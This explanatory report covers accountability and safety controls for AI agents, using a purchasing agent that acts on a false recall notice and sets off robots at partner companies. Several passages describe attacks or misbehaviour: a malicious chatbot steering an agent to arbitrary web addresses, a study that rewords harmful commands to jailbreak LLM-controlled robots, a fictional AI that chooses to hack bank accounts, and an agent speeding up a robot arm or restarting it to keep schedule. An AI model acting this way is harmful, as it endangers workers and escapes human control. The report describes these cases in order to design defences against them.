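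Deployers can also introduce agents in stages. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave coding agents to its own staff first, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved servers before extending access to other agencies. A staged rollout limits the damage from early mistakes, but it can't replace limits on single actions, because an agent that has behaved well for months can still act on a false notice.

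### Why stopping the agent may not stop the work

Suppose the manufacturer has none of these limits. At 10:20 a warehouse worker finds good brackets that the records list as unusable, and the manufacturer switches off the agent. But the lorry still leaves on schedule at 13:00, and the robot keeps cutting until 14:20, when it has made all 500 brackets.

Some commands may still be in transit when the agent stops. Business software often holds messages in a queue so they survive a network failure, and the queue delivers them whether or not the sender is still running. The queue may also resend a message that got no reply. Revoking the agent's credentials prevents new requests but may not cancel a request that another system has already accepted.

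Other work is no longer under the agent's control. Once the supplier's software accepts the order, the cutting job belongs to the supplier and no longer depends on the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent has asked another agent to look for a second source of brackets, that search can also continue without it, because the other agent has its own copy of the goal. In what IMDA calls a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed, and there may be no central agent whose shutdown would stop the rest.

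Stopping the agent can create a new error if it interrupts a transaction. Suppose somebody switches the agent off after it sends the order but before it records the order number. The supplier now has an order that is missing from the manufacturer's records. When the agent starts again, it finds low stock and no order, so it orders another 500. To prevent this, the purchasing software can save a unique number for each order before sending it. After a restart, the agent resends the order under the same number, and the supplier's software rejects the duplicate.

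### Halting a chain of three companies

IMDA advises deployers to plan how to halt an agent, how to terminate it after a catastrophic malfunction, and what fallback arrangements to use. The Chinese Opinions call for tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Neither scheme specifies the order in which to halt work at several companies, but the grading of actions suggests one.

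In this example, stopping the robot is more urgent than stopping the agent's orders at the source, because the robot does something irreversible every 36 seconds and the agent has released only one order. The source still matters, since the agent may send more orders while people deal with the first. If it were releasing one a minute, stopping them would be just as urgent. Different people control the two systems, so they can act at the same time.

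1. The manufacturer's buyer phones the supplier's shift manager, who holds the cutting job at the next safe point. Meanwhile a colleague of the buyer blocks all new orders and stock changes from the agent in the purchasing software.
2. The haulier keeps the lorry at the depot or, if it has left, directs it to a safe place to wait.
3. All three companies hold the messages in their queues but don't delete them, because they will need them to work out what has happened.
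4. They compare order numbers and agree which jobs are finished, running or waiting.
5. Each company reverses what it can in its own systems.
6. The supplier corrects the false notice. Only then does the manufacturer restart the agent, at first with permission to read but not to order.

If the shift manager holds the job at 10:20, the robot has cut 100 brackets and the supplier can cancel the other 400, worth €3,200. If the manufacturer instead sends an email that nobody reads until noon, the robot has cut about 267 brackets. The contract should therefore include a phone number that someone answers whenever the robot is running. It should also settle who pays for lost machine time after a false alarm, because people may otherwise hesitate to call.

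Step 5 relies on compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. Cancelling an order is one, but it may carry a fee, and the cancellation message may not arrive. Correcting the stock count is another, and it is easy to get wrong. If workers have used 15 brackets since the agent changed the record, restoring the old count of 600 would make it 15 too high. The manufacturer should instead add back the 500 that the agent removed and keep the later changes.

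Nobody can turn the 100 finished brackets back into steel plate, but the manufacturer could take them in place of next week's order. It would then still need the lorry, which is a reason to compare records before cancelling everything. If the robot had been cutting parts to a one-off design, the supplier might have to scrap them.

The false notice has to be removed before the agent runs again. Otherwise the agent will read it again, take the same 500 brackets off the records and place the same order.

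### Testing the stop

IMDA recommends that deployers attempt forbidden actions before launch to check that the restrictions work. For the property company City Developments Limited, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent would reveal data to people without access to it. Knovel used seven accounts and four areas of data, and approached the forbidden subjects indirectly over several turns. In another trial, by Google and several Singapore agencies, testers used a malicious chatbot to tell an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and in some instances the agent did. This is good evidence that such tests find weaknesses, but it concerns what agents can reach, not how quickly people can stop them.

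To test the stop, the three companies could load the robot with scrap, put a false recall notice for a dummy part into the portal, and let the agent order the part. They would time how long the robot keeps cutting after the alarm, count the parts it makes in that time, and check whether their order records match afterwards. They should also watch for new orders over the next day, since a delayed message or a second agent might restart the work. A useful test includes bad conditions, such as a night shift, a failed network connection or a buyer who doesn't pick up the phone.

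A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop works reliably. A stop that fails one time in ten will still pass three drills in a row 73% of the time. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten, assuming that each drill is a fair and independent test. Three companies won't interrupt production that often, but they can run the software part automatically every night with simulated orders and include the robot and the lorry only in a few full drills a year.

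The drills should also cover what happens after the stop, because the manufacturer still needs brackets while the agent is off. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a job by hand once agents have taken it over. Buyers could practise by occasionally placing the weekly order themselves, counting the stock on the shelves and phoning the supplier.

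## Naming in advance who answers for an agent's actions

Answering for an agent means stepping in when it goes wrong, explaining what it did and correcting the cause. The pump manufacturer can stop its purchasing agent within minutes only if that is already somebody's job. Somebody also has to explain the 500 unwanted brackets to the supplier and change the setup so that the next false notice doesn't lead to another order. Having these duties doesn't necessarily mean being to blame or paying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, focusing on who must pay leaves out other useful parts of responsibility, such as the duty to give an account.

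Some regulators already require named people to take responsibility. UK financial regulation, for example, makes individual senior managers responsible for particular parts of a firm's business. But Reed and colleagues cite a 2026 review from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that the regulator may struggle to identify a responsible party when AI makes the decisions. Some philosophers go further and argue that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for certain actions of a machine.

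### The argument that nobody can fairly answer

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues in four steps.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it sets out what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as described, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't.
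3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over some of its actions, and it would be unfair to hold either responsible for those.

Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make occasional errors even if it is built correctly. Matthias also rejects the reply that the manufacturer can predict performance statistically, because a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular trip will go well. He thinks society won't give up such machines, since simpler ones can't do the work.

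The third step fits today's agents imperfectly, because most language-model agents don't retrain their model while they work. They are still hard to predict, since they choose their own actions, and Reed and colleagues mention research on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour changes as it interacts more. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that someone who can't predict an action also can't control it, which seems too strong. The pump manufacturer can't predict which order the agent will place tomorrow, but it can prevent the agent from ordering more than 200 brackets at a time.

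*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither intended nor foresaw. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, but the more it chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

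Sparrow doesn't apply this conclusion to every machine that acts alone. He compares existing weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing answers for shells that land off target. He thinks the difficulty begins when a machine's choices are in some real sense its own, though he leaves that boundary vague. A purchasing agent probably still falls on the same side as artillery. His premise about just war also doesn't carry over to business, because few people would call it unethical to buy brackets through a process that occasionally goes wrong with nobody at fault. The premise applies more strongly to a driverless lorry, which can kill someone.

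### Many hands

An older problem, known as "many hands", is that responsibility is hard to assign when many people each had a little control over an outcome. It is one of four barriers to accountability in computerized societies that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, and that Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit for machine learning. The other three are developers excusing errors as unavoidable bugs, people blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

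The false recall is mostly a problem of many hands. Suppose a clerk at the supplier typed the wrong batch number. The manufacturer's purchasing department had let the agent change stock records, its integrator had set no daily limit, and the supplier had let large orders start the robot without review. Each controlled part of the process, and any one of them might have prevented the loss by deciding differently. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced such responsibility gaps long before machines could learn.

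Naming a person only produces a scapegoat if nobody had control, but if control was scattered, the companies can gather enough of it in a few roles to make the naming fair. Scattered knowledge is harder to gather because, as Reed and colleagues note, companies in a supply chain may keep known risks to themselves for commercial reasons.

### The replies, tested on the bracket order

A common argument is that whoever puts an agent to work chooses to take the risk. Medsker and Virmani (2026) defend a version of this argument in *The accountability vacuum*. They object that calling a failure "autonomous behaviour" ends the inquiry too early, because people defined the agent's permissions and authorised its use.

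This works well for the pump manufacturer, which chose to let its agent act on a portal that another company writes to, and for the supplier, which chose to let orders start a robot. It works less well for the haulier, whose dispatch software accepted an ordinary booking. The haulier may not have known that the order came from an agent, so it could hardly have weighed the risk. Before a company could say that the next one accepted the risk, it would have to tell that company that an agent is acting and within what limits.

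Another reply accepts that sometimes nobody is culpable but denies that this is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute it to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge may collapse despite every reasonable precaution by its builders, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. The objection holds for the bracket order, since the manufacturer has no settled standard for whether its agent should have confirmed a recall of 500 parts by phone. It will weaken as standards develop.

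People might also accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. The manufacturer's head of purchasing could sign such an agreement for every order the agent places. The supplier would then know whom to phone, and the head of purchasing would have a strong reason to check the agent's limits before signing.

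But if her employer just adds a line to her job description, she hasn't freely accepted responsibility. The condition of high standing may help, because a senior person can refuse to sign until the company fixes the setup. Her signature would cover only the manufacturer's part, so the supplier and the haulier would each need someone to sign for theirs. Signing probably couldn't make her blameworthy for something she couldn't have foreseen, but it can make it fair to expect an explanation and a correction from her.

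If an agent has no owner to take responsibility for it, the agent itself might be held responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They borrow a remedy from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim if its owners don't appear. A court might similarly seize an agent's funds or software. This would do little for the bracket supplier, because the purchasing agent has no money of its own. It also has an owner, who shouldn't be able to shift responsibility to the agent.

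The most useful reply comes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who argue that the responsibility gap is at least four separate gaps. These gaps apply quite differently to the bracket order.

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm. If the clerk made an ordinary typing mistake and everyone else took reasonable care, that may simply be true.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own decisions because they don't understand the system behind them. The head of purchasing can't tell the supplier why her company ordered 500 brackets unless she can see what the agent read.
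- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. This gap doesn't arise for a private pump maker, but it would if a city water authority bought its brackets through a contractor's agent.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or aren't able or motivated to do it. Before the false notice, nobody had the job of asking whether a recall could start a robot.

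Naming someone in advance mainly addresses active responsibility. It also helps with moral accountability if that person has the records, but people must still judge culpability after the event. A company can therefore be fair in naming someone to answer for an agent even if Matthias is right that sometimes nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that responsibility gaps affect one another, so closing one with a new law or a technical tool may leave the others open.

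### What control a named person needs

Naming someone to answer for an agent's actions is fair only if that person has some real control over the agent. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

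The bracket agent does poorly on both tracking and tracing. An experienced buyer would probably have found it odd that a recall covered 500 of the 600 brackets in stock, and would have phoned the supplier. Tracking failed because the agent's workflow had no step where that reason for doubt could change what the agent did. Tracing also fails if nobody at the manufacturer knows that a change to the stock records can set off a robot at another company.

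Neither condition requires a person to watch every action. A car that brakes for pedestrians faster than any human could is responding to the right reason, provided somebody understood and approved how it brakes. For a named role, the two conditions amount to four questions, shown here for the head of purchasing.

- **Knowledge:** can she say what would make the agent place an unusually large order, and what that order would set off?
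- **Authority:** may she halt the agent without asking a director, even if the halt costs the supplier machine time?
- **Time:** the robot starts 20 minutes after the order, so will a warning reach her or her stand-in before then?
- **Means:** can she block orders in the purchasing software herself, and does she have the shift manager's phone number?

The question about knowledge is for tracing responsibility. The other three are about whether the named person's reasons can still change what happens. If she doesn't have enough time, the manufacturer can ask the supplier to hold large orders for longer, or it can instead name the person who sets the agent's limits, because that person can do the work before launch. For a car's braking, only the second option is possible. Asking her to approve every order would give her time, but she would probably soon stop reading them.

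### The safety driver in Tempe

Companies often name the person nearest to the machine as responsible, though that person may have the least influence over how it works. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents with automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

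On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had registered an imminent collision, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit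 her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers could review recordings of the drivers but rarely did. The investigators also criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests.

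In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. At the end of 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora.

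Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had the authority and the means to take over, and she would probably have had the time if she had been watching the road, but not if she had relied on the warning. The four questions also leave out whether an ordinary person can keep watching a machine that nearly always works, which mattered in Tempe. Uber could have done something about that problem and, according to the investigators, did too little. The idea fits the consequences much better, because Vasquez is the only person convicted and she had no say over the crew size, the braking delay or the disabled brakes.

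### Whom people blame

Customers, colleagues and jurors have their own intuitions about who caused a harm, so experiments on blame are relevant to deciding in advance who answers for an agent's actions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants, who read a fictional story about the hacking of bank accounts. In every study but the third, an AI system did the hacking after an exchange with a human user. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

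In the first study, 50 people read that a user called Henry Brown had asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and that the AI itself had chosen to hack. On average, they rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses. In the second study, 159 people each read one of three versions of the story.

| Version of the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
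| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed depending on who chose the hacking, but who chose the goal made little difference. Brown still scored 48 as a cause in the last version, where he had only told the AI about his political plans. An agent that chooses its own way to reach a goal matches the middle row. If people judge real cases this way, many will readily accept that the software was to blame when a company's agent does damage, which is the scapegoating that Nissenbaum warned about.

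The third study, with 160 people, swapped the roles. When the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the bank, participants rated the human above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30, a far wider gap than when the AI made the choice. People apparently hold a human more fully responsible than a machine for the same decision.

The last two studies, again with 160 people each, added more parties to the story. One introduced a developer who either ignored worrying test results or never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer a major cause in both cases, although the developer was far removed from the hacking. In the case without tests, where the AI chose to hack, they rated the user significantly lower than people had in the second study, but rated the AI about the same. The other study divided the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts. In the version where the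 AI chose to hack, the user's score as a cause was 25, half of what it was when the story described a single system.

The division of the AI may not explain all of that drop, because Carro and Lagnado compared separately recruited groups whose average age was 38 in the second study and 45 in the fifth. Every story was about hacking bank accounts, and none included an employer or a supervisor, so the studies can't show how people would judge someone like Vasquez.

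Carro and Lagnado found that people went on holding humans responsible even when the AI chose the means. They say this runs counter to the responsibility gap, but Matthias argued that such judgements would be unfair, not that people would stop making them. The results are better evidence that a role table should give each part of the work to one person. People seem to expect less of the user when a story contains more parties, so a list of everyone involved in a workflow could make each of them look less responsible.

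### A role table for the bracket order

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends that smaller companies give every agent a business owner and a technical owner. It also proposes a one-page "agent charter" that sets out the agent's purpose, users, data sources, permitted and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. The advice is sensible but untested, since this is a position paper without field data. It is also written for a single company, while the bracket order needs named people at four companies.

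| Part of the work | Who answers | What they can do without asking anyone | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall notices in the portal | Supplier's quality manager | Withdraw a notice, or confirm it by phone | Duty quality engineer |
| What the agent buys | Manufacturer's head of purchasing, as business owner | Block or cancel orders and lower the daily limit | Senior buyer |
| The agent's software, access and records | Manufacturer's IT manager, as technical owner | Suspend the agent and retrieve what it read and did | On-call engineer |
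| The link between the portal and the purchasing software | Integrator's service manager | Disconnect the link | Service desk lead |
| The cutting job | Supplier's shift manager | Hold the robot at a safe point | Deputy shift manager |
| The lorry | Haulier's duty dispatcher | Recall or redirect it | Second dispatcher |
| Anything that crosses company lines | Manufacturer's operations director | Call the others together and give outsiders one account | Head of purchasing |

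The real document should list people's names and phone numbers, not just job titles. The last row is included because several parties contribute to what the agent does, and without it a cyclist injured by the lorry could get four partial explanations from four companies. The table omits the model's developer because it can't intervene in individual orders, but the technical owner should have a contact there for reporting faults. The table doesn't settle who pays for the brackets or for the cyclist's injuries.

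A table like this is easy to fill in and then forget. Several signs suggest that the head of purchasing owns the agent only on paper:

- She learned that she was the owner after something went wrong.
- She needs a colleague's password or a director's permission to halt the agent.
- She has never halted it, even in a drill.
- Other people change the agent's model, tools or limits without telling her.
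- She is the named owner of so many agents that she can't say what this one may do.
- Her targets reward only the number of orders, so every halt counts against her.
- She hears about the agent's mistakes from the supplier before she hears about them from her own staff.

Some of these, such as a missing password, are easy to fix. If she can't get the authority or the time, the company should replace her name in the table with the name of whoever is withholding them.

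## Keeping factory machines safe when an agent directs them

The bracket supplier's shift manager can pause the cutting robot within minutes of a phone call, but when a worker steps into a robot's path, it must stop in under a second, whatever an agent has planned. Factories can handle this by letting the agent propose plans, settings or code, while independent safety functions limit what the machine can physically do.

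Suppose the supplier installs a robot arm that lifts finished brackets onto pallets, and an agent plans the arm's work. The agent sends each job to the robot's controller, which moves the arm. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm and sends its readings to a safety controller, which can slow the arm or cut its power. The safety controller runs its own tested program, which the agent can't change. Even if the agent requests a dangerous movement because it misread an order or an attacker has taken it over, the arm still stops when somebody comes too close.

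The safety controller uses the arm's speed and its distance from people, not the agent's plan. Engineers can therefore protect people near the arm without predicting what the agent will do, which partly answers Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines.

The separation fails if the agent can access the safety settings. Engineers often edit the ordinary program and the safety program on the same computer, so an agent that writes code there needs an account that can't open the safety program.

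### How machines stop

A person who notices danger triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a scanner detects somebody or a gate opens. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, adds a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a normal stop should itself be safe, for example by not dropping the load, and should reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

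Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once and leaves the brakes to halt the machine.
- **Category 1** slows the machine under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** slows the machine under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 can still be dangerous, because an arm that loses power can leave its planned path and some grippers drop what they are holding. Category 2 allows a quick restart, but a fault or a new command could move the arm while someone is beside it. It is suitable as a protective stop only if a safety function checks that the arm stays still.

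An agent that is behind schedule might send a restart command as soon as a robot arm stops. A restart interlock blocks such commands until a person has checked that nobody is near the arm and pressed a reset button outside the danger area. The agent should then recheck the position of the arm and any part in the gripper before resuming its plan, since both may have moved.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

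Another standard, ISO 13849-1, defines performance levels for safety functions, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level sets a maximum average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is a fault that leaves the function unable to work when needed. Level c allows fewer than three such failures per million hours and level d fewer than one. Safety integrity levels (SIL) are a similar scale.

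IBF Solutions lists default levels from the part of ISO 10218 that covers complete installations:

| Safety function | Result | Required? | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous movement ceases | Always | c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazards that the protective device covers cease | Always | d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function, such as a switch a technician must keep pressed | Protective stop on release | Under certain conditions | d or SIL 2 |
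| Reduced speed | At most 250 mm/s | Always | d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop probably has the lowest default because it is a backup that depends on a person noticing the danger. Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

Testing alone could hardly show that an agent meets level d. To be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, engineers would need three million hours of operation without one. Running around the clock, one robot would take about 340 years to reach that total and 1,000 robots would take about four months, and a new model could mean starting again. Safety functions reach these levels because engineers build them from simple components with known failure rates, often with two channels that check each other.

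### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, that the new one requires more than 20, and that every robot manufacturer now has gaps to address. Manufacturers also have more ways to show that a function is reliable enough. The old minimum was level d with a prescribed architecture. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists one new alternative, SIL 2 with a dangerous-failure probability below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 2.3 million hours.

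The standard now has two classes of robot. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and usually requires only level b. Class II includes nearly everything else, and the palletising arm would almost certainly belong there.

Part 1 also has new clauses on cybersecurity, remote control and a single point of control, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment. A single point of control is especially relevant to agents because an agent is another remote source of commands. While a technician is controlling the arm with a handheld unit, no command from the agent should be able to move it.

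Part 2 is for integrators, who have to assess the whole installation, including the gripper, the parts it carries and the people nearby. It now incorporates the rules for robots that share space with people. A person may guide the robot by hand, the robot may slow or stop as someone approaches, or the integrator may limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. The force and pressure limits differ between a hand that the robot clamps and an arm that it pushes aside. Pressure matters most at sharp edges, so an agent that switches production to a bracket with a sharper corner can invalidate a contact test without changing the robot's speed.

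Part 2 alone now runs to more than 250 pages, which could be a burden for a small integrator. But following the standard has a legal advantage. The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a robot built to them meets the legal requirements they cover.

### Working out a safe distance

If the arm isn't fenced off, the scanner has to detect people early enough for it to stop before they reach it. The minimum distance is the sum of four parts:

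- how far the person walks while the system reacts and the arm stops
- how far the arm moves while the system reacts
- how far the arm moves while it brakes
- margins for measurement error and for a hand reaching ahead of the body

With the person's speed *p*, the arm's speed *v*, the reaction time *t*, the deceleration *a* and the margins *m*, the distance is

*S* = *p*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

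The table uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and margins of 0.2 m.

| Arm's speed | Person's travel | Arm's travel during reaction | Arm's braking distance | Margins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.56 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 2.64 m |

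Doubling the arm's speed from 1 to 2 m/s more than doubles the distance it must keep from a person, because its braking distance quadruples and the person has more time to walk towards it while it slows down.

Suppose the integrator tested the arm at 1 m/s and set the scanner to stop it when someone comes within 1.30 m. The agent later falls behind schedule and doubles the arm's speed. If a worker walks straight towards the arm while it swings towards them, it reaches them about 0.4 seconds after the scanner detects them, still moving at roughly 1.3 m/s. Every component has worked as designed, but 1.30 m is too short a distance for the new speed.

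A safety function that caps the arm at 1 m/s prevents this, whatever speed the agent requests. Alternatively, the safety controller could extend the stopping zone to 2.64 m whenever the arm runs faster. This would allow more output when nobody is around, but the larger zone would take up more floor space, and people walking past would stop the arm more often.

A speed cap isn't enough if the agent can also change the load. If a heavier part reduced the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the arm would need 1.86 m even at 1 m/s. The integrator should therefore measure stopping with the heaviest load and the arm fully extended, and base the safety settings on the worst result.

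### Advice, settings and code

When an agent only advises, a person still chooses the machine's settings. *Agentic Industrial AI* (2026), an overview by the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes several such agents. In the KARL project, an agent retrieves production plans and helps shift supervisors draw up staff rotas. Another application gives engineers ranked recommendations for welding aluminium car parts. EDI, the company that makes the underlying software, calls the applications successful but gives no error rates, so these examples show that agents are used this way but provide little evidence of how often their advice is wrong.

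The next step is to let the agent change settings within tested bounds. The supplier might allow any speed up to 1 m/s, loads up to 10 kg and four pallet patterns, and have the controller reject everything else. The bounds have to cover combinations as well as single settings, because a speed and a load that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. This is probably the best compromise for routine production, since the agent can adapt to orders and engineers can still test the extremes.

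There is some evidence that a learned system can safely adjust a running process. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that one had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The system had learned its control strategy by trial and error and set the valves directly. It controlled only that column, so the result is little evidence of how safely an agent built on a general-purpose language model would do the same.

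Letting an agent write controller code gives it the most freedom. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to catch its mistakes. A language model wrote the code, and a grammar checker, a compiler and a formal verifier (a program that checks code against rules written in mathematical form) returned errors for it to correct. The success rate rose from 47% to 72%, so more than a quarter of attempts still failed. Newer models probably do better, but even with them the verifier can only check rules somebody has written. If nobody specifies that the gripper must stay closed during a stop, code that opens it can pass.

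Language models have also controlled robots directly, with mixed results. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the AI testing company Andon Labs had models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through office errands, such as finding and delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning multi-step movements and with social understanding. These models are now more than a year old, so the 40% figure is likely out of date. The robot in these tests was slow and light, but a similar misjudgement by a palletising arm could crush somebody's hand.

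Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues used one language model to reword harmful commands until another, which controlled a robot, accepted them. The method often succeeded in 100% of attempts on the three systems they tested, which included a commercial robot dog. These results measure a determined attacker's success, not how often robots go wrong in ordinary use, and the models were from 2024 or earlier. The results are still a good reason to design the safety functions as if an attacker could send any command the agent can.

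### Harm that safety functions miss

The scanner and the speed cap protect people near the arm, but they don't check whether the arm is doing the right job. An agent could select the wrong grade of steel and have the robots make weak brackets all night without triggering a protective stop. A bracket could then crack at a customer's site and let a pump come loose. The supplier needs separate checks on the material and the first finished parts before the rest of the batch goes ahead.

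An agent can damage equipment in much the same way. If it pushes a cutting tool through steel faster to save time, the tool may break, even if a guarded enclosure keeps it from hurting anyone. Motor drives usually limit current and temperature, but slow wear can continue for weeks without triggering those limits, so saving a few seconds per bracket may eventually ruin one of the supplier's spindles.

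Unsafe recipes are the most serious case. In a chemical plant, an agent might shorten a batch by adding the second ingredient faster. The temperature looks normal at first, but unreacted material builds up and then reacts, releasing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. Automatic shutdown systems respond to high temperature or pressure. However, engineers set the shutdown thresholds and size the relief valves for the reactions they have analysed, so a new recipe can be dangerous even if every instrument works.

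Stopping isn't always safe in a chemical plant. If a shutdown cuts the power to a stirrer or a cooling pump, the reaction may get worse. Process engineers should therefore approve whole recipes, including the order of ingredients, the feed rates and what happens after an interruption. The agent should choose only from those recipes.

### The December 2025 guidance

Operational technology means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The most specific official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

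The guidance treats language models differently from other AI. Companies already use predictive models close to machinery, for example to detect early signs of a fault, but they typically use language models in their business networks. Because language models can invent plausible data, CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Under this guidance, the palletising agent could choose the next pallet but should not decide whether a worker is far enough away.

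CISA also advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, but warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person has time to approve a recipe or a new program but not an emergency stop, so human approval can't replace a safety function.

CISA prefers network designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent way in. This suits an agent that only advises, but an agent that changes settings needs some route to the machine. The supplier could have the agent leave each proposed setting in a holding area outside the plant network. Software on the plant's side would then collect the setting, check it against the tested bounds and discard it if it falls outside them.

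Every AI-enabled process should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for switching back, such as how far the AI's accuracy can drop. The palletising arm could switch to a fixed program at half speed, provided somebody still knows how to run it. CISA also advises training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including separate temperature sensors and what they see and hear.

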